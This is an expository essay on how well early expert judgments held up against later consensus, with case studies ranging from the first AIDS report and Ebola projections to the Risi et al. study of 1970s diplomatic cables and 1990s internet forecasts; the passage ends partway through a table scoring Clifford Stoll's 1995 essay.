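# How well early expert judgments of unprecedented events held up

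## How an early judgment can be checked against what came later

An early judgment is a statement about an event, recorded while the event was still unfolding. Doctors, diplomats, journalists and forecasters make such judgments when something unprecedented happens, and some of their records survive. A reader can check one by comparing it with the later consensus, meaning what most informed people in the relevant fields accept once the evidence has accumulated.

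AIDS is a convenient example. On June 5, 1981, the weekly bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published a report by Gottlieb, Schanker and colleagues on five young men in Los Angeles. All five were homosexual and had been healthy, but they had a pneumonia that doctors otherwise saw almost only in people with severely weakened immune systems. In an editorial note, the CDC connected the illness either with "some aspect of a homosexual lifestyle" or with a disease caught through sex. It noted that all five men had signs of infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can weaken immunity for a while. It also suggested, as it recalled in *First Report of AIDS* (2001), that the men's cellular immunity had failed. Curran (1996), who coordinated the CDC's task force on the outbreak, identified the report as the first published on AIDS.

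The cause turned out to be HIV, a sexually transmitted virus that nobody had identified in 1981. The note's guess about sexual contact was therefore right, but its guess about lifestyle was wrong, and cytomegalovirus was not the cause. The note gave no estimate of how large the epidemic would become, and HIV went on to kill tens of millions of people. Whether the note "got AIDS right" depends on which of its statements are checked and whether the missing estimate counts.

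### Five kinds of judgment

It helps to sort early judgments by the question they answer, because different evidence settles each question and it arrives at different speeds.

| Question | Example, for an unfamiliar illness | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | These patients all have the same new disorder | More cases and better tests, often within months |
| By what mechanism? | It spreads through sex | Laboratory work and contact tracing, over months or years |
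| How large will it be? | There will be 10,000 cases by next December | A count on the stated date |
| What will it change in society? | People will marry younger | Surveys from before and after, and an argument about cause |
| How much will it matter? | Historians will rank it with the influenza of 1918 | The opinion of later generations, which they can revise |

Judgments of an event's size are the easiest to check, provided the forecaster named a date and somebody counted. Judgments about its effects on society are harder. "People will marry younger because of the epidemic" claims both that people will marry younger and that the epidemic will be the cause, and marriage statistics test only the first claim. Judgments of historical importance are the hardest to check. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that nobody can know an event's historical importance at the time, because it depends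 on things that have not happened yet.

The same person can do well on one question and badly on another. A virologist may describe a mechanism correctly in the first week but misjudge the number of deaths by a factor of a hundred, so a single overall rating of the virologist would hide most of the useful information.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

When a forecaster states a confidence level for each judgment, it can be compared with the share of judgments that prove right. The forecaster is well calibrated if the two match. For example, if a forecaster gives each of ten statements a 70% probability, about seven should prove true. If only five do, the forecaster looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer right about 15% of the time by chance. A larger sample gives stronger evidence. If the statements are independent of one another, a perfectly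 calibrated forecaster would almost never get only fifty out of a hundred right.

A single probability for a single event can't be checked this way. If a forecaster said 20% and the event happened, the forecaster may still have been right, because things with a 20% chance sometimes happen. Good calibration also doesn't prove insight. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

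Forecasters often estimate a quantity by giving a range, such as "I am 75% sure that deaths by December will fall between 20,000 and 60,000." Interval coverage is the share of such ranges that contain the true value. About six of eight 75% ranges should contain it. If only three do, the forecaster has made the ranges too narrow. Width matters too, because a range from zero to the country's population will always contain the true number of deaths but is uninformative.

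A pooled forecast averages the probabilities that several people give. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 30%, 60% and 90%, so the pooled forecast is 60%, and the event happens. One common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. The three individual errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.22, and the pooled forecast's error is 0.16. The difference, 0.06, is the variance of the three forecasts. This relation always holds for squared error, so a pooled forecast never does worse than its members do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree. It can still do worse than the best individual forecast, as it does here. Averaging also does not remove a mistake that everybody shares. If all three people had said 10% because they relied on the same bad data, the pooled forecast would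 also have been 10%.

### Hindsight bias

People who check an old judgment usually know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in Israeli students in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). They read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar cases, two from history and two from psychotherapy. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, who had some 12,000 brave fighters on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders knew only war on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were each also told that a different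 one of the outcomes had happened, so three of them were given a false outcome.

English-speaking students who saw no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkas had won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who saw no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four cases, and in every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

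The endings also changed which facts students considered important. Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Those who saw no ending rated it 4.28, and those who read that the Gurkas won rated it 4.11.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence. Somebody who has seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, may reasonably raise the Gurkas' chances after another Gurka victory. The problem arises if people can't set that knowledge aside when they need to. Fischhoff asked 80 more students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it, and the stated outcome still gained 9.2 points. When another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending, the gain was 8.7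 points.

The size of hindsight bias for short texts about remote events has become less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups. When they combined all the comparisons, the effect was 0.12. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites many different experimental and real-world settings in which researchers found the bias. According to the review, warning people about the bias has no discernible benefit, but helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might help.

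The more practical worry is that people misremember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the results they believed had happened. Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, found the same bias in North Americans who had estimated case and death counts in mid-2020 and tried to recall their estimates eight to ten weeks later. Yet these people called the pandemic unforeseeable, so misremembering a prediction and believing that one could have predicted the event appear to be separate.

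People's memories of their past views can also shift to fit their present loyalties. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a German study that surveyed people in 2020 and again at the end of 2022. Vaccinated respondents tended to overstate how much risk they had seen in 2020 and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated respondents understated both. Interviews in which experts recall their early judgments are therefore poor evidence of what those judgments were. Checking an early judgment requires a record from the time, and the reader has to decide what any ambiguous sentence in it predicted before looking up what happened.

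### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a set of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

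The risk was 8% in both versions, and the students knew it. The outcome could therefore change their ratings without changing their idea of the odds, which distinguishes this bias from Fischhoff's. In a later experiment with money, even the result of a rejected gamble affected ratings. A man who took a sure $200 instead of a gamble on $300 was rated higher when the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30) than when it would have paid (9.3).

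Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most of them thought outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said they should not. This difference may explain some of the larger effect in the repeat. But the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias, rating the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

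Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey grant that a bad result is a reason for suspicion when the person evaluating a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that one can learn something about the odds from the results of many similar decisions. Whether an early judgment matched the later consensus should be assessed separately from whether it was reasonable on the evidence of its day, because a lucky guess can match the consensus without having been reasonable.

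### Quotations, vague words and forecasts that people prevented

Much of the popular record of expert prediction consists of famous blunders. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that the world needed about five computers, but nobody has produced a record from the time in which he says it. Genuine quotations can mislead too, because editors choose which ones to print. If experts make 1,000 predictions and 900 come true, an editor can still fill a page with the 20 silliest failures and leave out the successes. Collections of predictions that came true make experts look more accurate than they were. Researchers can avoid both biases by fixing the sample before they look at the results, for instance by taking every cable in an archive or every answer to a survey.

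A vague forecast cannot be scored, because no outcome would prove it wrong. "The network may transform commerce in the coming years" has no date and no threshold, and "may" is compatible with nothing happening. "At least a tenth of retail sales will take place online by 2005, with 60% confidence" can be scored because it gives a date, a threshold and a probability. A review should still report the statements it could not score, because a forecaster with three clear successes and forty unscorable remarks has a weaker record than the three successes alone suggest.

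Other forecasts turn out wrong because people believe them and act on them. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have a total of about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases (*Questions and Answers*, 2014). Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved. Meltzer, Knust and colleagues (2014) built the underlying model to help plan more disease control. More control followed, and the whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases.

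The estimate was too high by a factor of about 19 if it is read as a prediction, but it described what would happen without a response. Because people did respond, it can't be scored against the outcome. Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen could make the same defence, so the original text has to state the condition, and there has to be evidence that people changed course. Forecasters can also include the response in their models. The model in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* did this by letting behaviour and control measures change over time.

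### When the later consensus is wrong or missing

Checking an early judgment against a later consensus works only if the consensus is sound, and sometimes it is not. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Britain's First World War debts to the United States. The historian Robert Self concluded in 2006 that the friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt had in effect settled the issue in 1940. Archival work in both countries has since revealed decades of further diplomatic friction, and Britain never paid. A diplomat who wrote in 1950 that the debts were still causing friction would have looked wrong in 2006 and right in 2022. On a larger scale, the historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that the opening of the Soviet archives in the 1990s would force scholars to discard a huge amount of earlier writing on the Soviet Union.

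The people who form a consensus also know how the event turned out, so they are open to the same hindsight bias as Fischhoff's students. On some questions no consensus forms, and early judgments on those questions are left unscored rather than counted as half right.

Gill and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long study of political experts, propose in the *American Historical Review* that historians predict what unseen evidence will show and then check. They call such a prediction a retrodiction. The simplest version is a paragraph or appendix in an ordinary article that lists what the author expects closed files to contain and how confident the author is about each item. Two political scientists, Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth, did something close to this in 2000 for the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War. A historian could also publish predictions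 just before visiting an archive, as scientists register a hypothesis before an experiment. Others could search published books for implicit retrodictions and score them, although many will be too loosely worded to score, and authors usually don't state their confidence.

The most ambitious version is a tournament in which participants predict the contents of recently released documents they have not seen. The organisers supply some background and record each answer with the participant's reasons and stated confidence. With enough questions, they could measure calibration, which a handful of claims from one book does not allow. An advantage over ordinary forecasting is that the events are over, so nobody can react to a prediction and make it false.

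Historians may object that the past is too particular for success in one case to carry over to another. Gill and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether this is true, because nobody has tested it at scale. Another objection is that scholars already revise their views when new papers appear. Gill and colleagues respond that such revisions are rare and seldom explain where the earlier guess went wrong. This second answer is probably the stronger, since it describes a gap in the record that exists whatever a tournament might find. A retrodiction can never be scored if the files it concerns were destroyed in war or never existed. A newly opened file can establish what a minister knew or wrote in a given year, so the method suits questions of fact and mechanism far better than questions of importance.

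## Which events of the 1970s diplomats thought important

In 1965, Arthur Danto used a thought experiment to argue against judgments of historical importance made at the time of the events. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. Even this chronicler could never write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." In 1618 the chronicler would record that rebels in Prague threw officials out of a window, but not that thirty years of war would follow. Similarly, the chronicler would record Isaac Newton's birth in the same way as any other birth.

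Danto called sentences like the one about the war "narrative sentences". They describe an earlier event by referring to a later one, so they are true only if the later event takes place. Haddock notes in *Danto's Dialectic* (2008) that every statement of cause and effect is a narrative sentence, even one about striking a match. Claims of importance are also narrative sentences, because calling an event important largely means saying what came of it.

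An observer may also lack the concept that later makes an event interesting. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley, but neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left around them (Northcott 2026, *What did Danto show?*). Darwin later wrote that the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

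Philosophers disagree about how much follows from Danto's argument. Northcott accepts it but thinks it matters little in practice, since everyone already knows that explanations of unfinished events have to wait. He adds that biologists face the same problem, because when an animal population splits, they cannot tell for many generations whether a new species has begun. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. If that is right, the chronicler knew everything about Newton's birth itself and missed only its connection with later events. The most useful objection here is Haddock's, that Danto needs a further argument to show that knowing about a later event requires living after it. Someone who could reliably predict the future could know about the event before it happened.

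Even if nobody has such a method, people can guess. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the war would last thirty years, but somebody might have guessed that it would be long. People immediately called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic, and they still do. Evidence is needed to determine how often such guesses are right and how many important events people overlook.

### A test on two million cables

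Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, looked for that evidence in 1,952,029 cables, the messages that the US State Department and its posts abroad exchanged from 1973 to 1979. The department began storing cables electronically in 1973 and had released them only through 1979. The researchers used cables because their ideal data, a complete list of events rated for importance by people at the time and again by historians decades later, does not exist.

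Each cable counted as one event. This is crude, because a treaty negotiation can fill many cables, but diplomats had to write concisely and split long reports by subject. Most cables concerned matters such as officials' travel and embassy social functions, so the collection contains many events that seemed trivial at the time.

Risi and colleagues measured what diplomats thought important by scoring each cable on its markings. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 markings that seemed to show how much a message mattered to its sender. "Cherokee," for instance, meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable, "eyes only" restricted who could read it, and "secret" meant that its contents were sensitive. Markings like these added points, and tags for routine or administrative business subtracted them.

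The later judgment came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy. Government historians compile it decades after the events, and the law requires it to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable." The historians had selected 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand. Risi and colleagues counted those as historically important and the other 1,950,306 as unimportant, then checked how well the score predicted which cables the historians had chosen.

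### Precision, recall and F1

The share of cables sorted correctly is a useless measure here because the historians selected only 168 of the collection's 321,654 cables from 1979. A clerk who marked every cable unimportant would have been right 99.95% of the time but would have missed all 168.

Risi and colleagues therefore used two other measures, precision and recall. Both depend on a cutoff score, and the method flags every cable above it as one that historians will select. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians did select, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Recall is the share of selected cables that the method flagged, or hits divided by hits plus misses. A higher cutoff usually improves precision and lowers recall.

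The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is never more than twice the lower of the two numbers. A method that flags every cable gets perfect recall but still scores badly if few cables are important.

In 1979 the diplomats' markings flagged 770 cables, including 17 of the 168 that the historians had selected. Precision was therefore 17/770, or 2.2%, and recall was 17/168, or 10.1%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was about 0.036.

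Danto's argument covers every possible observer, including ones far better informed than a busy diplomat, so Risi and colleagues also built a machine-learning model, made up of many decision trees, to stand in for the ideal chronicler. Its inputs were the markings, other details such as subject tags, and the text itself, which a separate program had broken down into 500 topics. They trained the model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 to recognize the kind historians had selected, then used it to predict the historians' selection for 1979.

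| Cables of 1979 | Diplomats' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.036 | 0.147 |

Most of the model's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. The markings had identified 17 of the 168 selected cables, and the model identified only 3 of those 17. Together, the two methods identified 41.

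Both methods did far better than chance. A random cable from 1979 had about a 0.05% chance of selection, and a cable that the markings flagged had a chance more than forty times as high. But the test favoured both methods, because Risi and colleagues used whichever cutoff gave the highest F1 on the cables they were testing, which a diplomat in 1979 could not have known. The model had a further advantage because it learned from choices that historians made long after 1979.

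### Why F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.05

In a separate test of the markings, Risi and colleagues mixed the 1,723 cables that historians had selected from all seven years with different numbers of unselected ones. The best F1 score was 0.86 with equal numbers of each. It fell to 0.33 with fifty unselected cables for every selected one, to 0.24 with a hundred, and to 0.05 in the full collection, where the ratio was 1,132 to one. The figure of 0.036 is lower because it covers 1979 alone, from which the historians selected only about one cable in 1,900.

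The markings are equally informative in both samples, which differ only in the number of unimportant cables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cutoff flags 80% of the important cables and 5% of the rest. In the balanced sample it flags 1,378 important cables and 86 unimportant ones, so precision is 94% and F1 is 0.86. In the full collection it flags the same 1,378 important cables but about 97,500 unimportant ones, so precision drops to 1.4% and F1 to 0.03. A stricter cutoff would remove many of these false alarms but would also miss more important cables, so it can recover only part of the lost performance.

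The markings' low F1 score in the full collection can still reflect skill. A rule that flags every cable would score 0.67 in the balanced sample, not far below the markings' 0.86. In the full collection, the same rule would score about 0.002, while the markings score 0.05, more than twenty times as high.

In the balanced sample, the task amounts to picking which of two cables historians will value, given that they will value exactly one. The markings were usually enough for that. People living through events face something closer to the full collection, where important events are rare and their number is unknown. They can therefore be good at ranking events and still be wrong nearly every time they call one historic.

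### What the markings caught and missed

The markings were a good guide to importance at the very top of the scale. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution, the second treaty to limit strategic nuclear arms, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El Salvador. The people who handled these events evidently knew they were serious.

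One cable that looked unimportant was about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and the trained model gave it the second-lowest score of all the cables the historians selected. No other selected cable from the period resembled it, so the model had no earlier example to learn from. Scholars now see the cable as part of the history of gay rights. This is close to what Danto described, because the cable's importance depended on the movement's later successes, which nobody in the 1970s could have learned about from the archive.

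The markings and the model also failed in different ways. The markings mostly raised false alarms, many of them over sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model avoided many of these. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although its sender had marked it neither urgent nor restricted, because it gave more weight to the cable's topic, Iraqi politics, than to secrecy. Risi and colleagues expect overlooked events to be the larger problem for a model of this kind. They estimate that a version built for high recall might find more than 80% of the selected cables, but with many more false alarms.

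### Is it a fair test?

The markings on cables are a doubtful measure of what diplomats thought historic. Diplomats were not asked to predict what historians would find important, and they may classify a cable as secret to protect a source or send it urgently because somebody needs an answer by morning. When Risi and colleagues read the 25 highest-scoring false alarms, almost all were secret, and many carried the Cherokee marking or the urgent "flash" designation. They concede that the score is an imperfect stand-in and that they chose its weights subjectively. Some of the 753 false alarms of 1979 are therefore probably due to flaws in the score rather than diplomats' misjudgments.

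The number of cables would be a measure of importance less tied to secrecy. History Lab's *Machine Made History* describes a system from Columbia University that looks for dates when cables about a country or subject suddenly multiplied. It uses little more than dates and subject tags, so it can include 330,000 cables whose text is still secret. A burst of cables shows what occupied the State Department that week but, like secrecy, isn't a prediction of what historians would consider important.

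The trained model's results partly answer the objection about secrecy. Training could set the weight on secrecy as low as the evidence warranted, and the model still missed 141 of 168 cables.

A second objection is that the historians could not read two million cables, and when twenty cables cover one negotiation they may print a single representative one. If the model flags the other nineteen, they count as false alarms, although the negotiation was important. Risi and colleagues read all 200 cables that the model had flagged for 1979 and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as the hits. If those 83 count as correct, precision rises from 13.5% to 55%. With recall left at 16%, F1 rises from about 0.15 to 0.25 (Risi and colleagues give 0.14 and 0.24). Even after this large correction, the model still misses most of the cables the historians selected.

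The official series also prints memoranda and transcripts of telephone calls, so historians may document a crisis without using its cables. Secrecy also limits which documents they can include. In 1980 the State Department re-reviewed volumes it had already cleared for publication, and the head of its history office formally protested, according to the Office of the Historian's *No Policy Issue Can Be of Comparable Importance*. Because the series leaves out secret material, a score that rates secret documents as more important will tend to look less accurate when checked against it.

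A more basic gap is that nobody has measured how much historians agree with one another. An F1 score of 0.25 might be about as good as any method could achieve if two teams selecting independently from the same archive overlapped only slightly, but it would be poor if they agreed almost completely. Risi and colleagues raise the question of agreement but do not test it.

"Predicting History" concludes that Danto was "substantively correct," which goes somewhat further than its evidence. The failure of one score and one family of models cannot show that every possible observer would fail, and some of the errors come from the standard used to measure them. The results do support the narrower claim that the markings on 1970s cables contained real information about what historians would later value, but far too little to pick out the one cable in a thousand that they would.

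### Warnings before two surprises

Other researchers have used the same archive to study whether diplomats saw particular crises coming. The usual example of failure is Iran, where a revolution overthrew the Shah, a close American ally, in early 1979. In May 1977 the State Department judged him stronger at home than at any time in his 26 years of rule. Street protests turned deadly in January 1978. On November 9, 1978, about two months before the Shah left the country, Ambassador William Sullivan discussed the Shah's possible fall in a telegram titled "Thinking the Unthinkable."

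*New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (Connelly, Hicks and colleagues, 2021) combines close reading of memoirs and documents with measurements of the volume and emotional tone of the cables. It finds that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how severe the situation was until too late, while officials in Washington were busy with other events. *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (Balzer, 2019) instead blames policy, arguing that the Carter administration never reassessed its support for the Shah, even as the intelligence improved.

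The two explanations may apply to different months. Before November 1978, the embassy gave Washington little reason to reconsider. After that, Washington had Sullivan's telegram but did not act on it. President Carter complained that November about the quality of the political intelligence he was receiving. Takeyh quotes the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, as later admitting that his agency had not foreseen that a 78-year-old cleric in exile would unite the opposition.

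After a surprise of this kind, investigators usually find warnings in the files. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested whether such warnings had always been there for anyone who looked. They studied Iran and Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union invaded in December 1979, and compared the period before each crisis with the quiet years from 1973 to the mid-1970s, when raising no alarm was arguably correct. After removing duplicates and unreadable texts, they had 14,202 cables on Afghanistan and 31,326 on Iran.

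A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar lists. Kern and colleagues then looked for outliers, cables unlike the others sent in the same ninety days, because an outlier might be a lone warning. They also looked for sudden shifts in the average content or variety of a month's cables, which might show that separate reports together described a new situation. They repeated each search with several settings, because the settings affect how many outliers and shifts appear.

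Outliers were slightly more common in the first half of the period, so they did not build up before the crises. Shifts in content became more frequent as the crises approached, more clearly for Afghanistan than for Iran, but they were no larger than earlier ones. An analyst at the time had no obvious way to tell which outliers were warnings. A 1978 outlier about Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the revolution, acquiring arms from Libya looks like one now, but outliers from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest in Iran that led to nothing larger.

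This evidence is suggestive but weak. The method detects unusual content, and one of its strongest outliers was about trade in dried apricots, so equal numbers of unusual cables need not mean equal numbers of warnings. Kern and colleagues also ran no statistical tests, because nobody can say on what date "success" ended and "failure" began. They did not calculate an F1 score either, because they would have had to label which cables were warnings that analysts should have caught, and they already knew which crises had followed. Risi and colleagues did not have to do this labeling because the official historians had already supplied the labels. Kern and colleagues suggest that a group of analysts secretly label the signals in current reporting before the outcome is known.

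Former officials disagree about whether the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was an intelligence failure. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that the US government had foreseen the growing Soviet involvement well in advance. Douglas MacEachin, also of the CIA, counted it as a failure because the size of the invasion surprised policymakers. Gates acknowledged that analysts had expected the Soviets to intervene gradually, so they misjudged the scale.

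Iran is a similar case of diplomats noticing an event but misjudging its importance. Cables about the revolution were among the highest-scoring in the collection, so diplomats treated it as urgent. Yet according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American officials misread its significance for months after the Shah had gone. They tended to think that the new government would soon collapse or that Washington could come to terms with it.

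## What commentators said of the internet in the 1990s

Most American commentators of the mid-1990s noticed the internet, but they disagreed about how large it would grow and what it would change. Because they published their predictions, readers can still check them. Researchers at Elon University in North Carolina collected thousands of these predictions, using a method that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had devised for the telephone.

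### Pool's study of the telephone

*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) describes how Pool gathered 186 predictions spanning 65 years for *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) and sorted them into four types. Type A covers predictions of how people would use the telephone, such as calling a doctor at night. Type B covers a use and a social change that would result from it. Type C covers a change that would follow from wide use in general, such as people moving out of the cities, and type D covers everything else.

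Pool concluded that the best forecasters considered engineering and the market together. Most of the predictions he found contained little market analysis. An exception was a letter that Alexander Graham Bell wrote in 1878 to the organisers of a new telephone company. Bell compared the telephone with the gas and water mains of a large city, and expected wires to run from houses and shops to a central office that could connect any two customers. Bell was planning a business, so he had to consider both what engineers could build and what people would pay for.

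This finding calls for some caution, because Pool already knew which forecasts had come true when he looked for what the good forecasters had in common. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with their outcomes and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. These results are compatible with Pool's claim, which was about how people reasoned rather than their credentials, but they don't directly support it.

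Wise also found that people predicted new technologies more accurately than they predicted the effects of those technologies. The telephone engineer John Carty, who appears in Elon University's collection of old telephone predictions, made both kinds of prediction. In 1891 he thought wireless telephony was an interesting possibility, and he was right. He also expected a world telephone system to give all peoples a common language and unite them in peace.

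### Collecting predictions without scoring them

Book and Frontani, working with twelve students, applied Pool's scheme to 244 predictions about the internet made from 1993 to 1995. They searched the *New York Times*, *Wired*, other newspapers and magazines, and Nicholas Negroponte's influential book *Being Digital*. Compared with Pool's predictions, a slightly larger share concerned uses and a slightly smaller share concerned changes in society, but the difference was not significant.

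The researchers chose not to grade the predictions because most had no date or number to check. They also gave up sorting the forecasters by profession, since many had more than one. Their data therefore can't show whether engineers did better than journalists.

Book and Frontani conclude that the successful predictions far outweigh what forecasters missed. They mention several successes, such as predictions that people would buy books and airline tickets online, but give no count of failures. Without grades for the predictions, readers cannot tell from the study whether successes outnumbered failures.

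Their list of missing predictions is more useful. Forecasters were much better at predicting how people would use the internet than at working out who else would be affected. They expected families and friends to exchange emails, but none predicted a financial crisis at the US Postal Service. They expected online shopping, but none foresaw how much business it would bring to parcel companies. Only one mentioned spam, and thought users would control it with their own software. Few expected the internet to become important for advertising. Most expected producers to sell directly to consumers, and only the technology writer Esther Dyson predicted that people would still prefer to buy through middlemen.

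Some items on the list are also out of date. Book and Frontani considered it a serious omission that only one prediction dealt with internet service providers as the main middlemen, because in 2002 most Americans went online through a company such as AOL. The omission looks less serious now, because AOL became less important as people switched to broadband, and search engines and social networks took over much of its role as a gatekeeper.

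Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, a larger collection, followed in 2003. It contains more than 4,200 statements made by 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Professor Janna Anderson and 65 students compiled it by searching books, periodicals and databases for the names of 200 internet personalities, and also recorded predictions by anyone else they came across. Elon University acknowledges that Bill Gates and Negroponte are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions.

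*Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) recounts that people in the 1990s predicted the death of taxes, books, television, big corporations and major cities. Anderson's team did not score these predictions because it thought it was too soon, and from 2004 it turned to surveying experts about the future.

Counting database entries would be a poor way to score the commentators' predictions, because entries from the same essay share assumptions and so are not independent tests of judgment. For example, the database splits one essay by the astronomer Clifford Stoll into several entries, including one under general remarks and another under shopping. It would be fairer to take a few complete texts and assess the claims in each separately.

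### How many people would go online

Forecasts of the number of users are the easiest to check. In 1992 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted 100 million American users by the end of the decade and "tens of millions more" abroad. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, estimates that the United States had about 100 million users in 1999 and 120 million in 2000. Cerf's American forecast was accurate, but he underestimated the rest of the world, which had well over 100 million users. In 1994 he raised his worldwide forecast to 300 million. The ITU estimates that there were about 280 million users worldwide in 1999 and 400 million in 2000.

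Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. His guess was about 2.5 times too high, and the billionth user arrived around 2005. *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet* (Tait, 2016) gives 738 million users for 2000, which would make his guess look much more accurate, but that figure is the International Telecommunication Union's count of mobile phone subscriptions.

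Negroponte's other predictions often got the trend right but the date wrong. He expected readers to have software agents to assemble personal newspapers for them. Many people now read a personalised selection of news, but a company's software usually chooses it, partly to sell advertising. He also predicted that by 2000 more people would entertain themselves on the internet than by watching the television networks. According to the ratings company Nielsen, streaming first overtook broadcast and cable television combined in the United States in May 2025.

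Nicholas Negroponte's broadest claims held up less well than his narrower ones. In *Being Digital* he described the digital age as a force that would decentralise, globalise, harmonise and empower, which is too vague to score. He was more specific in 1997, when he told an audience in Brussels that children twenty years later would not know what nationalism was. By 2017 Britain had voted to leave the European Union, and nationalist parties were gaining votes in much of Europe.

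Negroponte called his prediction of a billion users a guess but attached no probability to it, and he may not have been confident in it. According to *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997), Pool once remarked that if three outcomes had chances of 30%, 30% and 40%, he would predict the third and also predict that he would be wrong.

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, predicted in *InfoWorld* magazine in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. There were serious failures that year, including one in August that left AOL's roughly six million subscribers without service for 19 hours, but the wider internet kept working and growing. Tait describes how Metcalfe blended a copy of his column with water at a conference in 1997 and ate it with a spoon.

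Unlike the CDC with its Ebola estimate, Metcalfe could not credibly say that his warning had led people to prevent the disaster. His forecast was unconditional, and network operators had a commercial reason to add capacity regardless of what he wrote.

### Stoll's essay, claim by claim

Stoll had used computer networks for two decades when *Newsweek* published his essay "The Internet? Bah!" in February 1995. The essay is now one of the best-known failed predictions about technology, though its individual claims have a more mixed record.

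| Stoll's position in 1995 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | American newspaper circulation fell by more than half | Failed |
| People will not soon buy books online | Amazon began selling them within five months | Failed |
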